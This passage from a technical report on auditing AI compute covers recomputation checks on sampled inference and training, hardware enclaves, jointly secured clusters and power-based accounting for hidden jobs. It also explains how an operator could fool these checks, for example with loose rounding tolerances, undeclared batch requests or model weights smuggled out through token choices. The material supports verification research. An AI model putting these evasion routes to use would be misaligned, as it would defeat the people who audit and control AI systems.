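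Rerunning a block in the protected processor also took about 60 times as long as the original work on the accelerator. If a second counts the same on either machine, these figures put the best unit size at about 20 seconds of training for a covert job of 720 GPU-hours. AFTUNE's largest blocks for this model contain about 1.4 seconds of training, which is finer than the running example requires. But AFTUNE has a different purpose, since its customer may care about one altered layer, and its blocks also have to fit into 16 GB of protected memory.

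The shape of a logged unit matters as well as its size. In another test, each unit was one complete training step, with all the model's layers. This slowed the training of Qwen3-14B by 64%, took 553 GB of storage and produced units too large for the protected memory.

Storage would be the biggest obstacle to using AFTUNE on everything. The 179 GB cover about two minutes of training, apparently on one accelerator. At that rate, 1,000 accelerators training for a month would produce about 3.6 million terabytes of evidence, or 5.4 million with the smallest blocks. The estimate for inference logs on the same cluster was about 1,000 terabytes. An operator can store less by saving the weights less often and recomputing the missing values when the auditor asks for them, but only if the recomputation exactly reproduces the original result.

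### Ballots and batches

Election officials have had to choose between large and small units for years. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count, and keep checking until the chance that a wrong result would survive is below a set limit, often 5%. In a batch audit, they draw whole batches, such as all the ballots from one precinct, and count each by hand. In a ballot audit, they draw single ballots and compare each with the machine's record of it.

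*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) compares batch audits with single-ballot audits for Connecticut, where voters cast 1.7 million ballots in 2024. With a 1% margin between the candidates and a 5% risk limit, people must read more than 500,000 ballots in a batch audit but only about 1,200 in an audit of single ballots. The effort in a batch audit is proportional to the average batch size, just as the auditor's recomputation is proportional to the size of a logged unit.

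*Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) gives a smaller example, an election with 20,000 ballot cards and a 5% margin. If auditors could check single cards, they would examine about 125. If half of the cards had no individual records and auditors had to count those by precinct, they would examine between 5,300 and 7,250 cards, depending on how the votes fell.

Stark also found a way to get much of the benefit without finer records. If a precinct of 1,000 voters reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, auditors can act as if the machine had recorded the precinct's average, 0.8 net votes for Alice, on every card. They draw individual cards and compare each with that average. In the small example this takes about 800 cards, or 170 if the precincts are nearly unanimous. In Georgia's 2022 audit, officials counted more than 231,000 cards, but Stark estimates that about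 1,300 would have been enough.

The method works because a precinct's total is the sum of its votes. But the hash of a large job is not the sum of the hashes of its parts, and an auditor who has only that hash can't check one minute of the job. An operator therefore can't use this method later to make up for coarse logging.

Elections also show that listing small units can take longer than checking them. To draw ballots fairly, officials need a manifest of how many ballots each batch contains, and the safest way to make one is to count every ballot by hand. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states with moderate margins, making the manifest takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time.

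One proposed method reduces the work of an audit. Officials first get rough batch sizes that they can trust, for instance by weighing the ballots to within 10%. They compare these with the exact sizes that the counting machines report, and then count only a random sample of batches by hand. By one estimate, this would make an audit of single ballots about 438 times faster for a 3% margin in California.

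An auditor could have the operator declare the exact size of every unit. The auditor would then compare these sizes with a coarse source that the operator doesn't control, such as the arrival times of hashes, and recompute a sample to see whether the declared sizes are right.

Fuller and colleagues also consider drawing a paper ballot first and then looking up its record, which resembles picking an accelerator and a moment and then asking for the log entry. They found that this is safe only if auditors also test for duplicate ballot numbers. If several ballots carry the same number, one true record can match all of them, and other records may match no ballot. Log auditors should likewise make sure that no entry accounts for two different stretches of accelerator time.

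### Which units suit AI

Several natural divisions of AI computation could serve as logged units.

| Unit | Rough size | Main difficulty for the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One accelerator's month | 720 GPU-hours | Has to check nearly all of them to catch the example's covert job |
| Job | Minutes to months of work | The operator decides where a job begins and ends |
| Training step | 2.8 GPU-hours, if a step takes ten seconds on 1,000 accelerators | Needs the weights from just before the step |
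| Customer request | About one GPU-second | Shares forward passes with other requests |
| Layer block in training | 0.2 to 1.4 GPU-seconds for Qwen3-14B in AFTUNE | Needs large amounts of stored data |
| Forward pass | About 1/40 of a second | Only the operator's own software can record it |

Chips are easy to count and inspect, but a month of one chip's work is far too large a unit. A job is also a poor unit unless the agreement limits job size or the auditor samples by time.

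For training, a single step is a small enough logged unit in the running example. If each step takes ten seconds on all 1,000 accelerators and the covert job runs on the whole cluster, a 95% chance of detection requires recomputing about 8,300 GPU-hours of work, a little over 1% of the month's compute. Dividing the model into ten groups of layers would reduce the recomputation to about 830 GPU-hours, but the operator would have to store or reconstruct the values that pass between the groups.

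For inference, a request is the obvious unit, because customers and operators already treat it as one. At about one GPU-second per request, 2,996 reruns would take less than an hour of accelerator time at the fleet's efficiency. Requests run less efficiently alone, because accelerators normally process many together. If the facility has to recreate a batch of 50 for each rerun, the total rises to about 42 GPU-hours, which is still very little.

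A unit can be smaller than a forward pass. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate values in a piece of inference and reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. This avoids the slow cryptographic proofs described earlier. In tests with an image classifier and with Llama-2-7B, the method detected several natural ways of faking the values. It gives weaker assurance per query than a full proof, so it suits audits that repeat the check many times. The auditor still has to draw a request before using the method to check it.

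It is less clear whether operators should have to log every forward pass now. The argument for requiring this is that exact recomputation needs the batch size, which can change at each pass. Without the batch size, the facility has to accept small differences between the logged and recomputed results, which could allow false work to go undetected.

The storage needed is also modest. Suppose each accelerator handles 50 requests at a time and produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, which is 40 forward passes a second. The example's cluster then runs about 100 billion passes in a month. Recording each pass's batch size in four bytes takes about 0.4 terabytes, and a separate 32-byte hash for each pass would take 3.3 terabytes.

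Smaller logged units could mean more work for operators if the records must also show how the server grouped requests. Cankaya and colleagues leave open the number of network packets in each hash, so the parties can make a network tap's units as small as they like. But a tap can't record how requests were grouped inside the cluster. To record that, operators would have to change their serving software. They would also have to keep the records correct at every pass, because an honest operator with a faulty log fails its checks.

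Recording internal values as well adds much more overhead. AFTUNE slowed inference with Qwen3-14B by 7% when it recorded activations at the edges of four-layer blocks and by 15% when it recorded them at every layer. A 15% slowdown is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's ceiling of 10% of the hardware price for the cost of a whole monitoring system.

The parties can resolve much of their disagreement by separating the size of a unit from the detail recorded inside it. A forward pass is a far smaller sampling unit than the example requires. Under the cost formula, units that small would be worthwhile for detecting a covert job of 720 GPU-hours only if logging each one took less than a billionth of a second of accelerator time. The operator can instead log a request or a minute of work as one unit and include the list of batch sizes in it. The facility can then rerun the work exactly without a separate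 commitment for every pass.

Operators that can't yet record batch sizes could start by logging requests and add the list of batch sizes when their software supports it. Until then, the auditor would have to compare results less strictly and expect each check to be less sensitive. Even doubling the number of checks to compensate would be feasible when each covers only a second of work.

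## Recomputing a sampled unit

An honest operator's results may differ slightly from the secure facility's, even with the same model and prompt, so the auditor must decide how much difference to accept. That choice determines how sensitive each check is and therefore how many checks the audit needs.

### Why honest reruns differ

Accelerators round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

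An accelerator splits the billions of additions in a forward pass into groups and does them in parallel. The grouping depends partly on the chip and partly on the kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Software libraries choose kernels according to the shape of the data, which depends on how many requests share the batch. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

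Text generation can magnify these differences. If two tokens have almost the same score, rounding may change which one is chosen, and every later token is then computed from a different context. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model that always chose the highest-scoring token gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of one prompt.

The facility can avoid this problem by running the prompt and the logged answer through the model together instead of generating a new answer. One forward pass gives the model's scores at every position, each based on the logged tokens before it, so a disputed token doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. Accelerators also process a finished text about three to five times as fast as they generate one.

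The simplest way to handle the small differences that remain in the scores is to tolerate them, but the auditor then can't detect any false description whose effect is smaller than the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues met this problem when they ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with two inference programs. The results from one program were about as far from the reference as those of a deliberately degraded setup, which stored the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers. They left that program out of their honest baseline because a tolerance wide enough for it could also have hidden the degraded setup.

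### Scoring many tokens

Statistical checks accept that individual tokens may differ and look for a pattern across many. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the random seed in the log. Most serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the facility can recreate it:

1. The facility runs the logged prompt and answer through the declared model.
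2. At each position, it adds the recreated noise to the model's scores and finds the token with the highest total.
3. It subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total.
4. It caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

gap = (s₁ + T × g₁) − (s₂ + T × g₂)

Here s is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The subscript 1 marks the facility's preferred token and 2 marks the logged one. If the totals are 7.31 for "cat", 7.30 for "dog" and 2.10 for "the", rounding could explain a log that contains "dog", where the gap is 0.01, but not one that contains "the", where the gap is 5.21.

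The seed makes the test strict, since more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Without the seed, an auditor can only check whether a text is about as probable as the model's texts usually are, and many false texts would pass. Karvonen and colleagues found that this check needs 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some deviations, and that it can do little better than chance when a false setup happens to have the right average.

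The tests used three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, and about a million tokens for each setup. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the 8-bit working memory. These figures are for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

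A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens but a longer log. The operator multiplies the model's internal activity by an agreed random matrix to shrink it to a few numbers, which it stores as a fingerprint. The facility does the same and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, and 4 to 20 were enough to detect the 8-bit memory. A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model generated it, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

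Differences between chips weaken both methods. When the operator and the facility both used H200 accelerators, fingerprints averaging 0.28 bytes per token could reveal the 8-bit memory in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the operator used an A100 and the facility an H200, the same accuracy required 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much. For the same model, Token-DiFR's standard score detected a temperature of 1.1 logged as 1.0 when the chips matched, but not when the honest baseline mixed the two chips.

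In the running example, a GPU-hour at 2,000 tokens a second contains 7.2 million tokens. If the whole hour ran on a compressed model, ten answers of 500 tokens would usually be enough to reveal it. The facility could test 3,000 GPU-hours this way in about two GPU-hours. But a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 mismatches in an honest log, so the auditor would want more tokens per unit and a stricter threshold. A single short answer contains too few tokens to reveal a subtle deviation by this method.

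### Scoring whole requests

*IMMACULATE* tests one request at a time. The service commits to the model's scores when it answers. For an audited request, a protected program recomputes the scores with more precise 32-bit numbers and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities at each token. It flags the request if too many tokens have a large distance. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when a model with 8 billion weights replaced it.

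The chance of flagging a single false request was 42% to 99% for a substituted model but 1.3% to 10.3% for 8-bit arithmetic. No honest request failed, but the tests covered too few requests to measure a very small false-alarm rate, so the stated rate of less than 1 in 100,000 is an extrapolation from the most extreme honest results.

*IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest service cheats on at least 10% of requests. If a check catches 1% of those, about one audited request in 1,000 reveals cheating, so auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of at least one detection. To protect honest services, the auditor rejects a service only if more than three requests are flagged in a day. A service that cheats on 10% of requests then has at least a 30% chance of rejection each day, and about a 1 in 40,000 chance of going a month without being rejected.

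The covert job in the running example is much smaller. Suppose the operator freed the 720 GPU-hours by serving some customers with 8-bit arithmetic, which at most doubles an accelerator's peak speed. At least 1,440 GPU-hours of requests, or 0.2% of the log, would be false. With a sensitivity of 1.3%, the auditor would need about 115,000 checks for a 95% chance of detection, and would expect about one false alarm. If the operator had used the 8-billion-weight model instead of the declared 70-billion-weight one, about 6,300 checks would be enough at a sensitivity of 42%.

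Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use similar scores for a different purpose, to stop someone from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre inside its answers. Their main result is a limit on how much information can be hidden, rather than the number of tokens needed to expose a deviation. For example, if a check would accept any of four tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most two bits.

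With a fixed seed, rounding allowed more than one possible next token at only about 2% of positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their check limits hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic, so a leak that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for an auditor planning thousands of checks. Neither they nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

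### Matching every bit

The auditor needs no tolerance if the facility can reproduce the operator's rounding. Cankaya tested whether this is possible with two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without turning on special settings for repeatability. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as they used the same accelerator type, software, number format, split across accelerators and batch size, which are the numerical properties listed earlier for a log entry.

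One comparison covered seven accelerator products, with ten runs on each. Different cards of the same product gave identical results, as did the H100 and the H200. The A100, A40, L40S and H100 all gave different results from one another. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 did not change results on the A100, but results from versions 11.8 and 12.1 differed by 1% to 5%.

The exception was kernels that use atomic operations, in which many parallel threads add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Cankaya found atomic operations in some kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with one such kernel and unrepeatable results with another, so an agreement could perhaps require operators to use the repeatable kind. Where no repeatable kernel exists, the auditor has to use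 statistical checks instead.

The facility could keep one of each type of accelerator. Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of an NVIDIA chip. For parts of Qwen3-4B, a small model, it matched results from A100, L40, L40S and H100 accelerators. In one test on the attention part of a layer, it reproduced all 71 million values. It failed in one operation on the H100 with a 100-token input, where NVIDIA's library switched to an unpublished kernel and about 38% of the values differed. The emulator doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the largest current models.

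Cankaya estimates that checking 50 batches of 64 requests each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than three GPU-hours in the running example. Emulation would occupy roughly 30 server processors for a day. If 0.1% of the requests are false, the check has a 96% chance of detecting it, assuming the 3,200 requests are independent draws.

That is too optimistic if false requests are concentrated in the same batches. If 0.1% of batches are entirely false and the rest are true, a sample of 50 batches has only a 5% chance of including a false one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor has to recompute about 3,000 batches, which takes around 160 GPU-hours, still only 0.02% of the month's computation.

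### Undeclared work in the same batch

Exact matching can also reveal a false batch size. If the log records a batch of 50 requests but the accelerator processed 60, the ten undeclared requests may change the rounding in the other answers, so a rerun with 50 could produce different bits.

A check with a tolerance would miss a wrong batch size. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 without emulation, a wrong batch size changed the numbers barely more than the change of chip did. A wrong number format changed them more than 20 times as much. An auditor using a different chip can therefore detect a compressed model but not a batch larger than declared.

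Even exact matching gives only partial evidence about a batch. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave the same result. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the processing of the prompt, though it could still affect the generation of the answer. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so a mismatch can show that the logged batch size is wrong but not what the extra requests were.

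The facility also cannot use the faster method of running the finished answer through the model in one pass. That pass adds numbers in a different order from token-by-token generation, and Cankaya could not detect the batch size used in generation from it, even on the same type of chip.

Some newer kernels, including those used by DeepSeek-V4, give the same result at every batch size. This makes honest reruns easier because the operator no longer has to log the batch size, but it also removes the evidence of undeclared requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the auditor needs to verify.

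| Check | What the operator logs besides prompt, answer and software | What it takes to expose a deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Random seed | About 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, 1,000 to 5,000 for 8-bit working memory |
| Activation-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Fingerprints, often under 1 byte per token | 2 tokens for 4-bit weights, 4 to 20 for 8-bit working memory |
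| *IMMACULATE* | Scores, about 1 kilobyte per token | One request has a 1.3% to 10.3% chance of exposing 8-bit arithmetic, and 42% to 99% for a substituted model |
| Bit-exact (Cankaya) | Hardware type, model layout, batch size at each pass and a hash of an internal result | One rerun, if the deviation changes any bit of the hashed result |

The exact method is the better goal for an audit between rivals, because an operator cannot blame a mismatch on rounding noise. The evidence for it so far comes from one researcher's experiments on NVIDIA chips. Token-DiFR is a reasonable check to start with, because operators can already log seeds.

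### Training has to be checked from a saved state

Every inference request starts from the same fixed weights, so the facility can rerun any request on its own. A training step, however, starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To check step 5,000 without a saved state, the facility would first have to repeat the 4,999 steps before it. The facility therefore reruns training from one of the saved states (checkpoints) in the training transcript and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

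Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of space. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 fill about 810 gigabytes. If the example's cluster trained such a model for 30 days with one step every ten seconds, saving the weights after every step would take 210 petabytes. Saving them after every tenth step would take 21 petabytes, but the facility would have to rerun an average of 4.5 earlier steps to reach the sampled one. The audit of training steps estimated earlier would then need about 46,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the month's computation, instead of 8,300.

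### From proof-of-learning to exact training

Jia and colleagues proposed a protocol of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier picks a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the second.

Later researchers showed that a record could pass proof-of-learning's closeness test without being the true history of a training run. Baker and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two properties. A record is faithful if rerunning the declared work gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could practically have produced such a record except by doing the work. Proof-of-learning tests faithfulness, which doesn't establish uniqueness.

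In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data, which adds tests for uniqueness. The trainer has to start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint performs better on the data the model has just seen, as models usually do. Experiments supported these tests, but few people have tried to defeat them. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

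Baker and colleagues list further constraints that could make a false record harder to produce. The auditor could check that the data shows no signs of manipulation, that the declared code has the structure of real training, and that the model improves with computation at about the same rate as other models. Compute accounting would also help by limiting the spare computation an operator could use to prepare a false record. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which set of constraints would be sufficient, and they would prefer a method with a theoretical guarantee.

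Any model that an operator serves on a large scale must have a declared training history. This requirement is particularly useful against the covert job. If the job trained a model that the operator later wants to offer to customers on that scale, the operator has to explain where the model came from, even if the original audit missed the training. The requirement doesn't help if the operator uses the model only on a small scale or in secret.

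The tolerance can also be removed from training, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) does across different types of accelerators. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between chips first appear in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make two chips agree when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near the midpoint, and the auditor copies it where the two chips could disagree. For example, suppose we round to whole numbers and one chip gets 2.4999 while the other gets 2.5001. If the trainer logged "down", both use 2.

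The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA chips, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. Both models were small. One was an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and the other was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, which was only fine-tuned. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Each step of fine-tuning GPT-2 added about 20 megabytes to the rounding log, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged directions.

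Both parties also hash their checkpoints into Merkle trees. If the roots differ, they can compare branches to find the first checkpoint where the two runs diverge, without exchanging all the weights.

The slowdown from making training reproducible is unknown at frontier scale and may be large. Large models train mostly with 16-bit numbers, and an A100's peak speed with these is 16 times its general-purpose speed with 32-bit numbers. If the auditor has the same type of chip as the operator, neither needs the extra precision, only kernels that always add in the same order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that such kernels slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Reproducibility is harder to achieve when a model's individual layers are split across several accelerators,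 because making the accelerators combine their results in a fixed order reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%.

### Proofs that reveal no data

All these checks require someone to handle the model and the data. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier let the operator keep both private, because the auditor receives only a proof. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce.

The following figures come from systems published between 2024 and early 2026.

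| What the system proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One forward pass (zkLLM) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | Karvonen and colleagues |
| One generated token | 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds | Karvonen and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
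| One full training step of an image classifier | 10 million weights | 22 minutes | *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* |

Training and auditing the image classifier with the rounding method took 6 seconds per step, so the proof took about 220 times as long.

For inference, proving each of 2,000 generated tokens separately with zkLLM would take about 18 days. But one pass over a finished answer gives the scores at every position, and proving that pass takes about 13 minutes if the text fits in it. Proving every request this way would still be impractical, but proofs for 3,000 sampled requests would take about 670 GPU-hours, which is consistent with Cankaya's estimate that a large fleet has enough compute for random proofs.

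Besides being slow, these systems work with exact integer arithmetic, so operators have to convert a model before proving anything about it. The proof then concerns an approximation of what the accelerator computed. This may be acceptable for showing that an answer came from a certain model, but in training, small differences accumulate over many steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that avoids the conversion. The trainer commits to intermediate results during training. When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen entries follow the rules of the chip's own arithmetic. If an error affects at least 1% of all entries, the chance that a check of 4,605 entries misses it is about 1 in 10²⁰. This uses the same sampling formula that gives the number of log entries to check.

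Nobody has built this system, but they estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, and that a working prototype would take about three years. The design leaves 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, in a model with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this, though they cite proofs of training steps for larger models. They presumably mean that nobody has done it for the chip's actual arithmetic, since the earlier systems used integers.

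### Who runs the check

A rerun needs a place that the operator trusts to keep its secrets and the auditor trusts to report the true result, while a proof doesn't need one. The three options differ mainly in speed and in what the parties have to trust.

| Where the check runs | Speed | What the parties must trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave in the operator's processors | About 20% slower than normal on an H100, hundreds of times slower than an accelerator on an ordinary processor | The chipmaker, and protection against an operator that has physical access |
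| Jointly secured cluster | About as fast as the original work on similar chips | Guards, inspections and the chips that the auditor supplies |
| Proof system | Hundreds of times slower than rerunning, or worse | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

*IMMACULATE* claims to need no trusted hardware, meaning no special accelerators, but its prototype runs the checks in an enclave on an ordinary processor. An enclave is a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor in which AFTUNE reruns blocks. The checks took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. If an average request takes one GPU-second, the 115,000 checks calculated above would take at least 12,800 hours of processor time.

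Security is a bigger concern than speed. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's protected-computing products in 2024. Enclaves may be adequate between a company and its customers, but two rival states would have to assume that the other side's intelligence services could mount stronger attacks than the student's.

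For such cases, Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that both sides secure. The auditor supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The operator controls the room, so it can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit how much information goes out, ideally to a single "match" or "mismatch" for each check. The cluster can be small because it reruns only a sample, and Cankaya's emulator might let it use simple processors that both sides find easier to inspect. Baker and colleagues still list building clusters that satisfy both sides as an unsolved task.

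A jointly secured cluster looks like the most practical choice for a demanding audit in the next few years, since it runs at full speed and doesn't depend on the operator's chips being secure. Proofs would be better for an operator that won't let its weights leave the building under any conditions, if the computation they require falls far enough.

### Work that leaves no trace in the result

A match shows that the declared inputs, software and model give the declared result. It doesn't show when or where the operator did the work, or how much computation it used. An operator might log the same calculation twice after doing it once, or declare code containing steps that never ran because the result didn't need them. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors look for duplicate entries, inspect code for unnecessary work and require intermediate results to match as well. They consider unnecessary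 work harder to rule out than the other problems.

A match also can't show that nothing else ran. Suppose the auditor draws a GPU-hour from the log, and the facility reproduces every answer in it, bit for bit, in 45 minutes on the same type of accelerator. During the other 15 minutes, the operator's accelerator may have been idle for lack of customer requests, or it may have run another job. The declared answers would be identical either way, so the auditor has to find out what the hardware was doing during that time.

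## Accounting for computation that is missing from the log

Compute accounting sets what the accelerators did, or could have done, against what the operator declared. The gap between the two totals is the unaccounted residual:

unaccounted residual = highest total that the evidence allows − declared computation

Suppose meters show that the example's cluster was active for between 700,000 and 715,000 GPU-hours, and the operator declared 695,000. At least 5,000 GPU-hours then need an explanation, such as maintenance tests that nobody logged. The residual is 20,000 GPU-hours, because the true total could be as high as 715,000. Even an honest operator will have a residual, because no measurement is exact.

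Ideally, the declared uses would add up to the total. The method covers only data centres the auditor knows about, and it can't replace the log. Cankaya expects that totals alone, such as the split between training and inference, would reveal too little about whether an operator followed rules on which models it may run and for what purposes.

### Two measures of utilisation

Counting the hours a chip was active is the easier part. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. Operators already track chip-hours because the industry bills customers by them.

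It is harder to tell how much a chip computed while it was active. Utilisation can be anything from below 1% to about 90% of peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. There are also two ways to measure it:

- **Model FLOP utilisation (MFU)** counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires.
- **Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU)** counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones.

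HFU and MFU are normally equal in inference but often differ in training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and keeping them all takes a lot of memory, so operators often discard some and recompute them when needed. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight and token, about 2 of them in the forward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total to about 8, so a chip with an HFU of 60% then has an MFU of only 45%.

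### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three methods, all of which rely on recomputation to confirm the declared work.

| Method | What the auditor measures | What the declared work explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed efficiency | Active chip-hours | Declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed MFU) |
| Measured operations | Hardware operations, inferred from power and other readings | Declared model FLOP × assumed ratio of HFU to MFU |
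| Physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power use or data traffic looks like that of a confirmed workload |

**Assumed efficiency** needs the fewest measurements. Suppose the example's 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, are active for ten days, or 240,000 chip-hours. The operator declares 4 × 10²³ FLOP of training, and recomputation supports the claim. At an assumed MFU of 50%, each chip-hour provides 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the declared training accounts for about 222,000 chip-hours and leaves 18,000 unaccounted for. At 60%, it accounts for only 185,000 and leaves 55,000.

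The difference of 37,000 chip-hours between the two answers can hurt either party. If the auditor assumes 50% but the operator's software reaches 60%, the auditor attributes 37,000 chip-hours to declared work that didn't need them, enough for about fifty covert jobs of 720 GPU-hours each. If the auditor assumes 60% but an honest operator reaches only 50%, the auditor suspects the operator of hiding 37,000 chip-hours that it spent on declared work.

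Baker and colleagues would set the assumed MFU high, which protects the auditor but can cast suspicion on an honest operator. To limit this, the auditor could use the best efficiency known for similar work instead of a theoretical maximum. The auditor could also help the operator reach that efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save money. This would transfer technology to a possible rival, but only a limited amount, because training already commonly reaches an MFU of around 50%.

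The secure facility can also time its reruns. If a rerun reproduces the results exactly with the declared software on the same type of chip, its duration indicates roughly how long the work should take. But a rerun on a few accelerators won't have the same delays as a job spread over a thousand, so the auditor still has to allow for some error.

Even a small error in the MFU estimate matters when the covert job is small. In this example, the auditor would have to know the true MFU to within about 0.16 percentage points to reduce the error to 720 chip-hours. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, apparently because of temperature. In the example, a 1% error is about 2,200 chip-hours.

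The **measured operations** method avoids assuming how efficiently the operator used its chips. The auditor multiplies the power reading at each moment by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, then adds up the results over the period. The auditor also needs a ratio to convert the declared model FLOP into hardware FLOP. The strictest ratio is 1, which allows no repeated operations.

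That choice suits inference but causes problems for training. If an honest operator repeats every forward pass, a training run of 4 × 10²³ model FLOP uses about 5.3 × 10²³ hardware FLOP. An auditor who assumes a ratio of 1 would find a quarter of the measured operations unexplained. The agreement could instead cap the ratio, but a low cap would make training noticeably less efficient.

The energy an operation uses also depends on the type of work, so an auditor might learn only that a reading fits one number of operations if the chip was training and a different number if it was doing inference. The operator would then have to show confirmed results for either training or inference.

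**Physical signatures** let the auditor use a comparison instead of the arithmetic. The auditor runs a declared workload on similar chips, records how power use or data traffic changes over time, and looks for the same pattern at the operator's site. The auditor then counts the matching chip-hours as explained. Researchers have not yet established how hard it would be to imitate a signature.

Where the auditor puts its meters affects all three methods. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the auditor then has to estimate and subtract the consumption of cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Metering each accelerator avoids most of the error in that estimate but could require changes to thousands of servers. Inspectors must also check for unmetered cables and generators.

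Some clusters also do non-AI work, such as scientific simulations, and the FLOP formulas for AI models don't apply to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move this work to other types of chip, or that the parties could agree on a separate check for it. If the work isn't sensitive, the auditor could inspect it.

### How much a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so readings from a trusted meter put some limit on the total amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated this limit for an A100 accelerator in an analysis revised in November 2026. They found that the limit is weak unless the auditor knows much more than the power reading.

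The calculation has two parts. The energy limit is the amount of covert work that could run on energy that the auditor can't confidently assign to declared work or overhead. The capacity limit is the amount that fits into the time the declared work leaves free. Covert work has to satisfy both, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

energy limit = (h × d + o) / c

capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

Both express covert operations as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format.

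| Term | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h | Declared work as a share of the chip's capacity | Between 0 and 1 |
| d | Uncertainty about the energy cost of a declared operation | 1.09 picojoules |
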